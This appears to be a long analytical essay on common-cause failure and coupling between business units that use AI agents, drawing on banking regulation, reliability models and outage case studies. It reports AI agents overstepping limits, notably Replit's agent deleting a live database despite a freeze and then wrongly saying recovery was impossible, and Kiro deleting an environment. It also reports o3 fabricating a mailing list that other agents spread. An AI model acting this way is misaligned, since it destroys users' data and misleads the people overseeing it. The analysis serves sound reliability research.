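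Ordinary testing often misses these mismatches. Only 6% of the integration tests for Spark, a data-processing program, ran it with other systems it depended on. When the researchers tested Spark with Hive, a system that stores tables, they found 15 new discrepancies. They also observed that the systems kept spare copies of data and components but had no backup for the connections between them. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) now provides a larger sample, with 950 incident reports from five cloud systems, including reports of cascading failures.

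### Ring-fenced banks

Boundaries can also be legal. Since 2019, the United Kingdom has required its largest retail banks to separate, or ring-fence, ordinary banking from investment banking so that risky trading does not endanger deposits. According to MPA's *UK banks gain more lending flexibility under revised ring-fencing regime*, the rules apply to banks with at least £35 billion in retail deposits, currently Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK.

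The law mainly limits which activities the ring-fenced bank may carry out and with whom. In 2026, the government proposed also giving each ring-fenced bank an allowance worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments adjusted for risk (Regulation Tomorrow, *HMT consults on ring-fencing reform*, 2026). ShareCompare (2026) reports that banks could use the allowance for activities the rules now prohibit. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets could put £10 billion into those activities. Capping the amount would limit the possible damage without requiring regulators to judge every activity in advance.

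Some banks complain that the separation is expensive because it makes them hold duplicate capital and place too much money inside the ring-fenced bank in advance to absorb losses, according to PwC. The government hopes that looser rules will unlock $108 billion of investment, as Prickett (2026) reported in *U.K. seeks to unlock $108B investment by relaxing banking ring-fencing rules*. That figure does not measure what the boundary has cost so far.

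HM Treasury's review of the rules, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, concluded in May 2026 that ring-fencing still supports financial stability but should be more flexible. Some banks, however, think newer consumer-protection laws have made the boundary redundant.

The dispute over shared services is about independence. Ring-fencing rules restrict how a ring-fenced bank shares operations, such as back-office work, with the rest of its group. If the investment bank collapsed and took the shared back office with it, the retail bank might be unable to process payments even if its own finances were sound. In July 2026, the banking regulator proposed removing these restrictions. PwC's *HMT and PRA consult on ring-fencing reforms* (2026) attributes the proposal to the maturity of other rules on keeping services running and winding up failing banks. The proposal is reasonable if those rules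 would keep the back office working after a collapse.

None of the five banks has failed since ring-fencing began, so nobody knows from experience whether the boundaries would hold, and a regulator can't let a large bank collapse to find out. An insurer can test its own boundaries more easily, by switching off the claims database on a quiet day and checking whether payments, underwriting and pricing continue to work.

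## Why separate units can still fail together

An insurer's four units could all fail on the same day because of something they share, such as the language model that runs their agents. Switching off the claims database to see whether the other three units keep working tests only whether they can do without claims.

The insurer's confusing policy form led to a common-cause failure, in which units fail together without one affecting another. Cutting every link between the units would not have prevented it, because they would still have used the same form and the same model.

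### What twenty agents share

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold, which is extra software that gives the model tools, memory and other services. A firm can reuse all three in every unit, and its agents usually share other things as well:

| What the agents share | How it could make all four units fail |
|---|---|
| Base model | It misreads the same form everywhere |
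| Prompts | One badly worded line, copied to every agent, changes how they all treat deductibles |
| Vendor | An outage at the vendor stops every agent |
| Retrieval data (documents the agents look things up in) | An outdated coverage guide supplies the same wrong rule to everyone |
| Updates | A new model version changes every agent's behaviour overnight |
| Checking tool | Its blind spot lets the same error through in every unit |

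If agents can edit the coverage guide, failures can cascade through it, as they can through the central policy record. Removing agents' write access prevents this but does not protect against a mistake that was in the guide from the start.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have used a simple model of common-cause failure since the 1970s. It divides each part's failures into those that arise in that part alone and those that come from a shared source and hit every part at once. The beta factor is the shared fraction. Engineers write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the β in Xie and colleagues' model of spreading claims, so call it c here. If each of n units fails on a fraction p of days, then:

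chance that all n fail on the same day ≈ cp + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ

Suppose that the agents in each of the insurer's four units fail on 2% of days. If the failures are independent, all four units fail together on 0.02⁴ of days, or about 1 in 6 million. If a tenth of each unit's failures come from a shared source, that source alone causes all four to fail together on 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of days, or 1 in 500. The insurer would then expect a total failure about every 16 months instead of every 17,000 years.

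| Number of units | All fail together, no shared failures | All fail together, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 day in 2,500 | 1 day in 430 |
| 3 | 1 day in 125,000 | 1 day in 499 |
| 4 | 1 day in 6.25 million | 1 day in 500 |

With shared failures, the third and fourth units add almost no protection. Reducing the failures that arise inside each unit doesn't help much either. Even if the insurer eliminated all of them, all four units would still fail together on 1 day in 500. To reduce that to 1 day in 1,000, it would have to halve the shared failures. A manager who looks at one unit at a time would not see the problem, because each unit fails on 2% of days whether or not failures are shared.

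In the model, every shared failure hits every unit, which is crude because a real flaw might affect only the two units that read policies. The insurer would also have to estimate c from its own incident records, and a firm that has just introduced agents has few. However, when failures are rare, c roughly equals the correlation between two units' failures, and researchers have measured such correlations between language models.

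### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

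Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that used models to screen applicants, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. With 20 employers and randomly assigned models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Not every shared rejection is a mistake, since some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable. But the rejections overlapped even though the employers never communicated. Several insurers that screen customers with models could likewise all reject the same customer.

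Measurements from 2026 also show models failing together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In June, Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reported that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%.

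Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose that three agents handle four equally common types of claim, and compare two patterns of error:

| Type of claim | Who errs, first pattern | Who errs, second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | Nobody |
| 2 | Only A | A and B |
| 3 | Only B | A and C |
| 4 | Only C | B and C |

In both patterns, each of the three agents errs on half the claims, and any two err together on a quarter. All three err together on a quarter of claims in the first pattern and never in the second. An insurer that compares its units two at a time could therefore miss the risk that all four fail together.

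On one mix of tests, Chen measured an average correlation of 0.46 between the errors of models from different vendors and 0.53 for models from the same vendor. On a harder test, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40. If c were 0.4 at the insurer, all four units would fail together on 1 day in 125. A c of 0.4 is probably too high for routine office work, because test designers deliberately include difficult questions. But the insurer's agents all run on one model, so 0.1 may be too low.

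### One file on 8.5 million computers

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration file for detecting suspicious activity to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, the file relied on 21 input values, but the program that used it supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the list of inputs, and because Falcon ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them.

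CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand.

No computer passed the fault to another. If a hospital's wards and accounts department both ran Falcon, both would have lost their computers even if their networks were completely separate. CrowdStrike did check the file, but its checking program also assumed 21 values, so it approved the file. Customers could choose to stay on an older version of Falcon, but that setting did not cover configuration files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once.

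### The outages of November 2026

The cause of the CrowdStrike failure was clear within days, but the cause of a series of failures in the United States in November 2026 is still disputed. Within a week, Microsoft's email service failed, the aviation regulator halted flights nationwide, transactions at JPMorgan Chase slowed, and a classified network at the National Security Agency became unreliable.

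Chase blamed the outages on a software bug in its own hardware systems and said other banks might have been affected where they were party to a transaction with it, according to Dina (2026), in *Chase blames a software bug for Monday's US online banking outages*. The other banks' statements are consistent with this: Bank of America said its systems worked normally all day, and U.S. Bank warned only of possible delays to transfers through the payment network Zelle. On this account, the trouble at other banks was a cascade, because it would not have occurred if they had not dealt with Chase that day.

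The NSA said its network had degraded during "scheduled routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). An unnamed person said it had been unstable for weeks (Matishak, 2026, *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*).

Neither statement mentions AI. That explanation came from other people:

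- **Unnamed sources:** three people told *The Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed rushed fixes for flaws that AI models had found. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, repeated the report without verifying it.
- **A senator's office:** a spokesperson for Mark Warner linked both the NSA and the bank outages to botched patches, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*.
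- **A bank's chief executive:** on November 24, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America said that real-time AI security patching was causing the recent glitches, as Betz (2026) reported in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. This is an attribution by a named banker, but about an industry-wide problem, and Bank of America had denied that its own systems failed on the day of the Chase outage.

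A surge in software patches is a plausible explanation for recent tech outages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A security executive quoted there said that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Forlini reported that Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws that one AI model had exposed.

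Others doubt that the failures had much in common. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, called them ordinary cascading failures. Microsoft cited a months-old bug combined with heavy traffic and reduced capacity. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government attributed the flight stoppage to a botched replacement of copper wires with fibre. Users filed more problem reports that week than in any other week of the past year, but the previous 30 days had three major outages, fewer than the typical five.

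Later reporting has not settled whether a patch introduced the software bug, and Chase did not say in its statements. On December 6, *'It is not cyber-related'* (Amure, 2026) still gave the bug as Chase's explanation. Wells Fargo customers could not log in on December 2, and the bank had not explained why by the next day.

If hurried patching did cause the failures at both Chase and the NSA, their common cause was the pressure to install many fixes quickly with little testing, not a shared faulty file. In that case, better separation between their networks would not have helped. Using different software might not have helped either, because AI tools find flaws in many kinds of software, and each kind needs patches.

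### Programs written separately

An obvious remedy is to run different units on different models. Engineers have tried a similar idea with ordinary software, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of a missile-defence program, which students at two universities wrote without working together. They ran each version on a million tests.

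Six versions of the program never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder to handle, and programmers got them wrong even when they made different mistakes.

Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed on about 700 of the million tests, while a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions failed on about 37. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than two. Separate programming therefore made the system much more reliable, but far less reliable than an engineer would have predicted by multiplying the failure rates.

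### What a second model is worth

Voting has helped less with language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

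Kohli converts the average correlation between errors, r, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models, and r was 0.39. Two models are worth 1.4 votes, five are worth 2.0 and nine are worth 2.2. Adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. An insurer that had nine similarly priced models read every policy would pay nine times as much as it would for one model, and get the equivalent of about two opinions.

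These results may somewhat understate the value of voting. People often disagreed about Kohli's items, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. A firm may also not know in advance which model is best for its work. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no vote could have beaten the six versions that never failed, but nobody could have identified them beforehand.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing to another family of models may achieve little. If two models err at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation r, then:

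chance that both err = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In their main comparison, pairs from the same family had a correlation of 0.36 and pairs from different families 0.26. The table applies these values to two agents that read the insurer's confusing policy form:

| Pair of agents | Error rates | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% and 10% | 4.2% |
| Different families | 10% and 10% | 3.3% |
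| Different families, second model weaker | 10% and 15% | 4.3% |
| Same family, both models better | 5% and 5% | 2.0% |

A less accurate second model cancels the benefit of diversity, and using better models helps more than using different ones. Gorbett and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. With one method, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for pairs from the same model family to 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods use the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents that exchange text.

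Model diversity is more useful against outages and bad updates, which have little to do with how a model reads a form. If the insurer used one vendor for claims and payments and another for underwriting and pricing, a faulty model update would stop at most half its agents, just as computers without Falcon kept running in 2024. However, staff would have to test every prompt on two models and maintain both. Using different models also does not prevent cascades. A phantom contact list, for example, has spread among agents running on a mix of models.

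### Releasing changes in stages

Staged release means applying a change to a few machines or agents first and waiting before applying it to the rest. It would have greatly reduced the damage from CrowdStrike's file, because the first computers would have crashed immediately, before the others received it. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged release for these files. An insurer organized into cells could update one cell at a time.

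A wrong reading is harder to notice than a crash. Suppose a new prompt makes agents misread 1 claim in 100, and the insurer tries it on one agent that handles 40 claims a day. The agent has only a 33% chance of misreading at least one claim on the first day. After five days the chance is 87%, and someone still has to notice the error. The length of each rollout stage should therefore depend on how many cases the firm needs to see.

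A longer trial cannot catch every fault. The bug Microsoft blamed was months old and caused trouble only when combined with other conditions. The insurer's agents may likewise work well for a year until a new policy form exposes a weakness they all share. Staged release spreads out changes to the agents, but an outside change can still reach all of them on the same day.

Firms need time to test security patches, but attackers can use a flaw while the fix is being tested. A firm can reduce this conflict by hurrying only the most urgent patches. Researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, but attackers are known to have used only 1,363 of them, according to figures in The Straits Times. Attackers have probably used more than that, and AI tools can help them exploit new flaws quickly, so a firm can't safely postpone all the other patches. It could still avoid installing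 hundreds of fixes on every important system in one night.

### Checkers that fail for different reasons

A checking tool protects the units only if it tends to be right when the agents are wrong. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, partly because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. If the insurer's checker runs on the same model as its claims agents, it may well approve their misreading of the form.

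Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. The insurer could ask each of two models, in separate questions, whether a contents limit is at least $90,000 and whether it is below $90,000. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. In tests on written answers, adjusted for models' tendency to say yes, this exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. But it misses consistent errors. If both models read a $40,000 limit as $400,000, they would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and so pass the check.

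A better checker gets its answer by a different method. It could compare each claim with underwriting's copy of the policy, as long as no agent filled in that copy from the printed form. The insurer could also have a person read a random sample of policies. If agents misread 10% of the policies on the new form, someone who carefully reads 30 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The sample can come from any unit that uses the form, because a misreading found in claims is a reason to check underwriting too.

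## How AI agents add coupling between units

Most of the separation between departments in an ordinary firm needs no design, because people don't have time to maintain many links. Simon traced this to a person's ability to carry on "only one conversation at a time", and compared this limit to chemical bonding. Two oxygen atoms that bond with each other use up their capacity for strong bonds, so the molecule they form stays separate from its neighbours. Similarly, if an assessor at the insurer has time for 48 ten-minute conversations a day and spends 40 of them with four colleagues in claims, only eight remain for everyone else in the company.

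AI agents largely escape the limit on human attention. Like a person, one copy of an agent works through a single stream of text, but a firm can start another copy for each conversation, and all the copies can use the same files. Each copy costs money, but rarely enough to keep departments apart. Weak coupling between departments was partly a by-product of scarce human attention, so firms have to design it deliberately once agents handle the communication.

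### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, offers a theory of what happens to organizations that lose this natural separation. It classifies systems by their interactions and their coupling. When interactions are linear, as on an assembly line, failures follow a sequence that operators expect and can see. When interactions are complex, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can observe at the time. By coupling, Perrow mainly meant how little slack a system has. In a loosely coupled system, work can wait or staff can do it another way, whereas in a tightly coupled one, each step follows quickly and in a fixed order.

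| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

Perrow expected accidents in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Small failures in these systems combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone understands them. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow also thought such systems were hard to control, because complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and an organization can't easily have both. He called accidents in these systems "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

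A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organizations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, in air traffic control, nuclear power and aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organizations. Carrier crews seemed to escape the dilemma about control. They followed rank in routine work, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, and even a junior sailor could halt flight operations. Constant training and overlapping checks also did much to prevent accidents.

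The dispute is hard to settle because a decade without a disaster is compatible with both theories. The Berkeley group also chose to study organizations because they were successful, and those organizations could spend far more on training and spare staff than an insurer can. Scott Sagan tested the two theories against close calls with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that Perrow's fit better.

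Agents can make an insurer's operations both more tightly coupled and more complex. A claim that used to wait overnight for the payments department now moves on in seconds, and agents affect one another through files and permissions that don't appear on any organization chart. The Berkeley group's findings on aircraft carriers are only partly reassuring. Carrier crews depend on people who notice something odd and stop the work, whereas the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs seldom acted on the warnings they had. Crews also practise the same task for years, while a firm may replace the model behind its agents every few months.

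Several incidents since 2025 show how agents create links between parts of a business. The companies involved often deny that AI was to blame. But most incidents have several causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented the harm. An agent's wrong action and a missing boundary can therefore both cause the same incident.

### Speed that outruns repair

Suppose an agent at the insurer wrongly changes one customer record every ten seconds, and a person needs five minutes to check and reverse each change. An hour of mistakes then takes 30 hours to repair, and meanwhile other units keep using the records.

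Approving each change beforehand is also limited by how many requests reviewers can examine. Reid and colleagues describe how overloaded reviewers begin to trust the output, stop forming their own view of the task and eventually approve by reflex. A firm may not notice, because this can go on for a long time before a serious error comes up for review.

A disputed case involves Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Sources told the *Financial Times* that part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's story, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review what they did.

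In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and argued that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 Regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that this other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

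The two accounts of the December interruption conflict less than their tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved, and the newspaper had already printed Amazon's explanation. If the sources are right, the harm required both an agent that chose deletion and a role that permitted it. The missing boundary was a limit on authority, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The failure did not spread to other Regions. Deletion is fast, so a boundary that had to react to it would probably have been too late.

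Agents may also be in charge of repairs. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, expects some firms to let agents respond to outages before any person does. Hochstein thinks this will often work, but that agents will eventually meet a failure they cannot fix and make it worse by trying. The people who take over will have to understand the original fault and everything the agents did afterwards, perhaps while the agents are still acting.

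Hochstein is making a forecast and describes no outage that has gone this way. But the mechanism does not depend on AI. Automatic load balancers made the AWS outage of October 2025 worse, and an agent can take a much wider range of actions than a load balancer. One engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly says that an agent responding to an incident can follow one wrong decision with further actions that build on the mistake.

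### Credentials that reach too far

An agent's credentials determine which systems its mistakes can reach. A broad credential gives one agent access to several systems. When several agents share a credential, repair is also slower. If agents from all four units log in to the policy record through the same account, the log shows that the account changed a limit but not which agent did it, so staff do not know which agent's other work to check.

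An incident in July 2025 showed the damage an AI agent can do with a broad credential. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr.

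The freeze was an instruction that nothing in the software enforced. SaaStr identifies the database as the larger problem. Development work and the live business shared one database, although Lemkin had assumed that development had its own, where mistakes would be harmless. Sharing it was a failure of near-decomposability at the most basic level.

AI was clearly one of the causes. The agent ran the destructive commands against its instructions, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent produced text about having panicked, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also wrongly reported that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin restored it by hand. Anyone who had relied on the agent's answer would have lost the data for good, because the information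 needed for the repair came from the same agent that had failed.

Replit then introduced automatic separation of development and live databases, better tools for restoring data and a planning-only mode for the agent. An insurer could create the same link between testing and live data without noticing. If an agent testing new premium rules connects to the live policy record because the test copy is out of date, a failed pricing experiment can change real customers' cover.

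The 2025 theft of credentials from Salesloft reached much further, although no agent made a mistake. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift holds tokens for its customers' other systems, such as the Salesforce databases where they keep sales contacts, so that it can pass on what visitors type. A token is a digital key that lets one program use another without a password, usually until it expires or someone cancels it.

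Intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client notice from the law firm McDermott. In August, they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The theft did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce's own platform (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google's investigators first described a problem with the link to Salesforce. Two days later, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) widened the warning and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly stolen.

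The same theft could have happened with an ordinary web form that stored the same keys, so AI was not the cause. But firms adopt agents partly for their connections to other systems, so they tend to hand out more such keys. Hundreds of companies that had no business with one another became exposed to the same failure because one supplier held a key to each. Nothing limited how much a stolen key could open. An insurer that keeps the keys to all four units in one agent platform creates a smaller version of this arrangement internally.

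### Acting for someone without permission

Narrow credentials can still fail to contain errors if agents act on one another's requests. Suppose the insurer now gives claims agents read-only access to the central policy record. A claims agent misreads a contents limit as $400,000, finds $40,000 in the record and cannot change it, so it asks an underwriting agent to correct the entry. The underwriting agent, which is allowed to edit limits, makes the change, and the database accepts it because the login is valid. The error has spread from claims to underwriting even though every permission was set correctly.

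Security engineers call the agent in the middle a confused deputy, a term the computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced in 1988. In Hardy's example, a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a protected directory so that it could store usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of a billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the file.

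Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to this because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. A fixed program passes on only the requests its programmers foresaw, but an agent can act on any request it can read. In some systems, an agent can also start a helper with wider permissions than its own. The helper may keep running after someone stops the agent that started it, so stopping an agent may not end its influence on other units.

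The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, may be a large example of this coupling. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's account that intruders used a sham interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools before they took the money. The company has since rebuilt systems and revoked the credentials of the engineers involved (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

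Late in November, Binance co-chief executive Yi He suggested that overly broad access, granted while the company was introducing its internal AI tools, might have contributed to the hack. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports this remark but adds that nobody has established the final technical cause. A security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* also described Binance's own AI tools as part of the attack. If the intruders used an AI tool with access they lacked, the tool extended that access to them.

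So far, AI looks like a route the intruders used, not the reason they got in. The missing boundary seems to have been a check on whose behalf the tool was acting. The same check would have stopped the insurer's wrong limit, although nobody at the insurer meant harm. It would have required the database to confirm that underwriting wanted the change, as well as that an underwriting agent was allowed to make it.

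### The contact list that never existed

Agents can also influence one another without sending each other requests, through the files and notes they leave behind. The best-documented example is the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer and a memory it writes itself. In the spring of 2025, the agents ran for about two hours a day, and they had chosen the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person.

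AI Digest, which runs the experiment, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that the search for a venue went badly. OpenAI's o3, which led the search, had made up a budget and a phone. The organizers eventually asked the agents to choose a park instead. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then built a sign-up form for guests, and the agents began deciding whom to invite.

At this point o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which it did not have. It told Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. The file had a plausible name and was stored with real work, so any agent that found it could take it for evidence that the list existed, even if that agent had played no part in the original exchange.

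All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list's contents, although visitors to the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced one made up of the other agents and the organizers' helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added the addresses of three venues. Eventually o3 contributed some media outlets in San Francisco.

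According to Reid and colleagues, each agent spent more than eight hours on the search. They write that a person stepped in to end it, while AI Digest's recap describes the agents giving up and recognizing that the list was imaginary. The event still took place on June 18, with 23 guests.

The AI agents caused this failure themselves, without an intruder or a careless administrator. One agent's invention would have been harmless if the others had checked it. AI Digest suspects that the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and then write them into their memories as facts. In its daily log, AI Digest describes the list as a collective hallucination that had spread through those memories. The agents had no mark on a file to show who had made it and on what evidence. Such a mark would have shown that Sonnet made the empty file and that the only evidence behind it was a request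 from o3.

Information, whether true or false, does not always spread this easily. In the same weeks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the story and emailed it to all the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest does not know why the agents remembered the imaginary list but not the artwork. The village was also a loose, playful setting, and its models are now old. An insurer would give its agents narrower tasks and assign owners to its records. But the basic conditions for this kind of spread, a shared folder and agents that write their own notes, are common in firms.

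Shared files change the arithmetic of how errors spread. With the insurer's earlier numbers, where an agent picks up a false claim from one source with probability 0.05 per round and drops it with probability 0.3, an error dies out if the four units are separate. Now put the claim in a file that all twenty agents read every round. Even if they never pass it to one another, the share s of agents that hold the claim settles at the level where as many drop it as pick it up:

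0.3 × s = 0.05 × (1 − s), so s = 1/7

About three of the twenty agents therefore rely on the false claim at any time while the file exists. Correcting the agents helps only briefly, because the claim stays in the file and agents read it there again. Staff have to find and correct the file, along with any private notes that agents have copied from it.

Repeated summarizing makes mistakes harder to catch. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can often catch a mistake during a session by comparing its notes with the log of what it did. After several rounds of summarizing, the next agent receives only the conclusion, without the evidence. At the insurer, a note such as "limit probably $400,000, line hard to read" might become "limit $400,000" by the end of the week. An underwriting agent that reads the shorter version has no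 reason to recheck the policy.

### One assistant for many units

A single assistant that serves several units links all of them, even if their own agents never interact. Adding one assistant that could read and write in both claims and underwriting raised the insurer's propagation cost from 50% to 100%. The figure rose because such an assistant may carry information from one unit to another or give every unit the same wrong answer.

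AI agents can pass private information between units because developers train most models on conversations with one person at a time. Reid and colleagues point out that such a model has no reliable way to track who is allowed to know what. In a study they cite by Mireshghallah and colleagues, agents summarizing meetings among several parties revealed private information in roughly 40% of cases, despite instructions to protect it. Other research they cite found that models get worse at withholding information as conversations grow longer, so short tests probably understate the problem.

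An assistant shared between units can spread errors as well as private information. Suppose claims staff ask it whether a customer's water damage looks like fraud. A day later, an underwriter asks it to summarize the same customer's history, and the summary includes the suspicion. Claims clears the customer within the week, but underwriting has already refused to renew the policy. Before the units shared an assistant, the suspicion would have stayed inside claims because nobody would have phoned underwriting about it while it was unconfirmed.

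An incident at Amazon partly illustrates the second mechanism, the shared wrong answer. In March 2026, Amazon denied reports that AI-written code had caused outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that in that one an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had allowed the mistake to have a broader impact than it should have.

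Amazon's conclusion that the cause was unrelated to AI is too strong, because by its own account the bad advice came from an AI tool. Other causes were the outdated wiki, the engineer's trust in the advice and the lack of a limit on how far one engineer's change could reach. A person who read the wiki directly might have made the same mistake, or might have noticed the date on the page. Amazon did not say whether the tool had given other teams the same advice. We can only infer that such errors spread between teams, since an assistant that reads an outdated page for one team will read it for the next team that asks.

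### When an agent removes a handoff

Agents can also remove links between units, which is a reason to worry less about the coupling they add. If one agent handles a claim that used to pass from an assessor to a fraud specialist and then to payments, two handoffs disappear, along with the chance of losing a detail at each. Some insurers have started to combine jobs in this way. Reid and colleagues mention Nemo, a system at the insurer Allianz that assesses, verifies and resolves simple claims within set procedures.

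A field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble provides evidence that AI can replace some contact between departments (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025, *The Cybernetic Teammate*). In the experiment, 776 of the company's professionals developed ideas for real product problems, either alone or in pairs with one person from the commercial side and one from research and development. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs could use an AI assistant.

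Without AI, pairs wrote better proposals than individuals by 0.24 standard deviations. Individuals with AI outperformed individuals without it by 0.37 standard deviations, so on average one person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. People from research had tended to propose technical ideas and people from the commercial side commercial ones, but with AI both groups wrote more balanced proposals. Each department could apparently get from AI some of what it used to need from the other.

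The experiment lasted a day and measured the quality of ideas, so it provides little evidence about errors in routine work. Participants used a chat assistant that could not change the company's records. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth, which suggests that the colleague from the other department still contributed something the assistant did not.

Survey results from software teams are more mixed. DORA, a Google research programme, surveys thousands of technology professionals each year about how they work and how often their releases cause problems. In 2024, a 25% rise in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in release stability. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with more software delivered, but still with less stability. Teams with loosely coupled systems gained from AI, while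 those with tightly coupled systems gained little or nothing.

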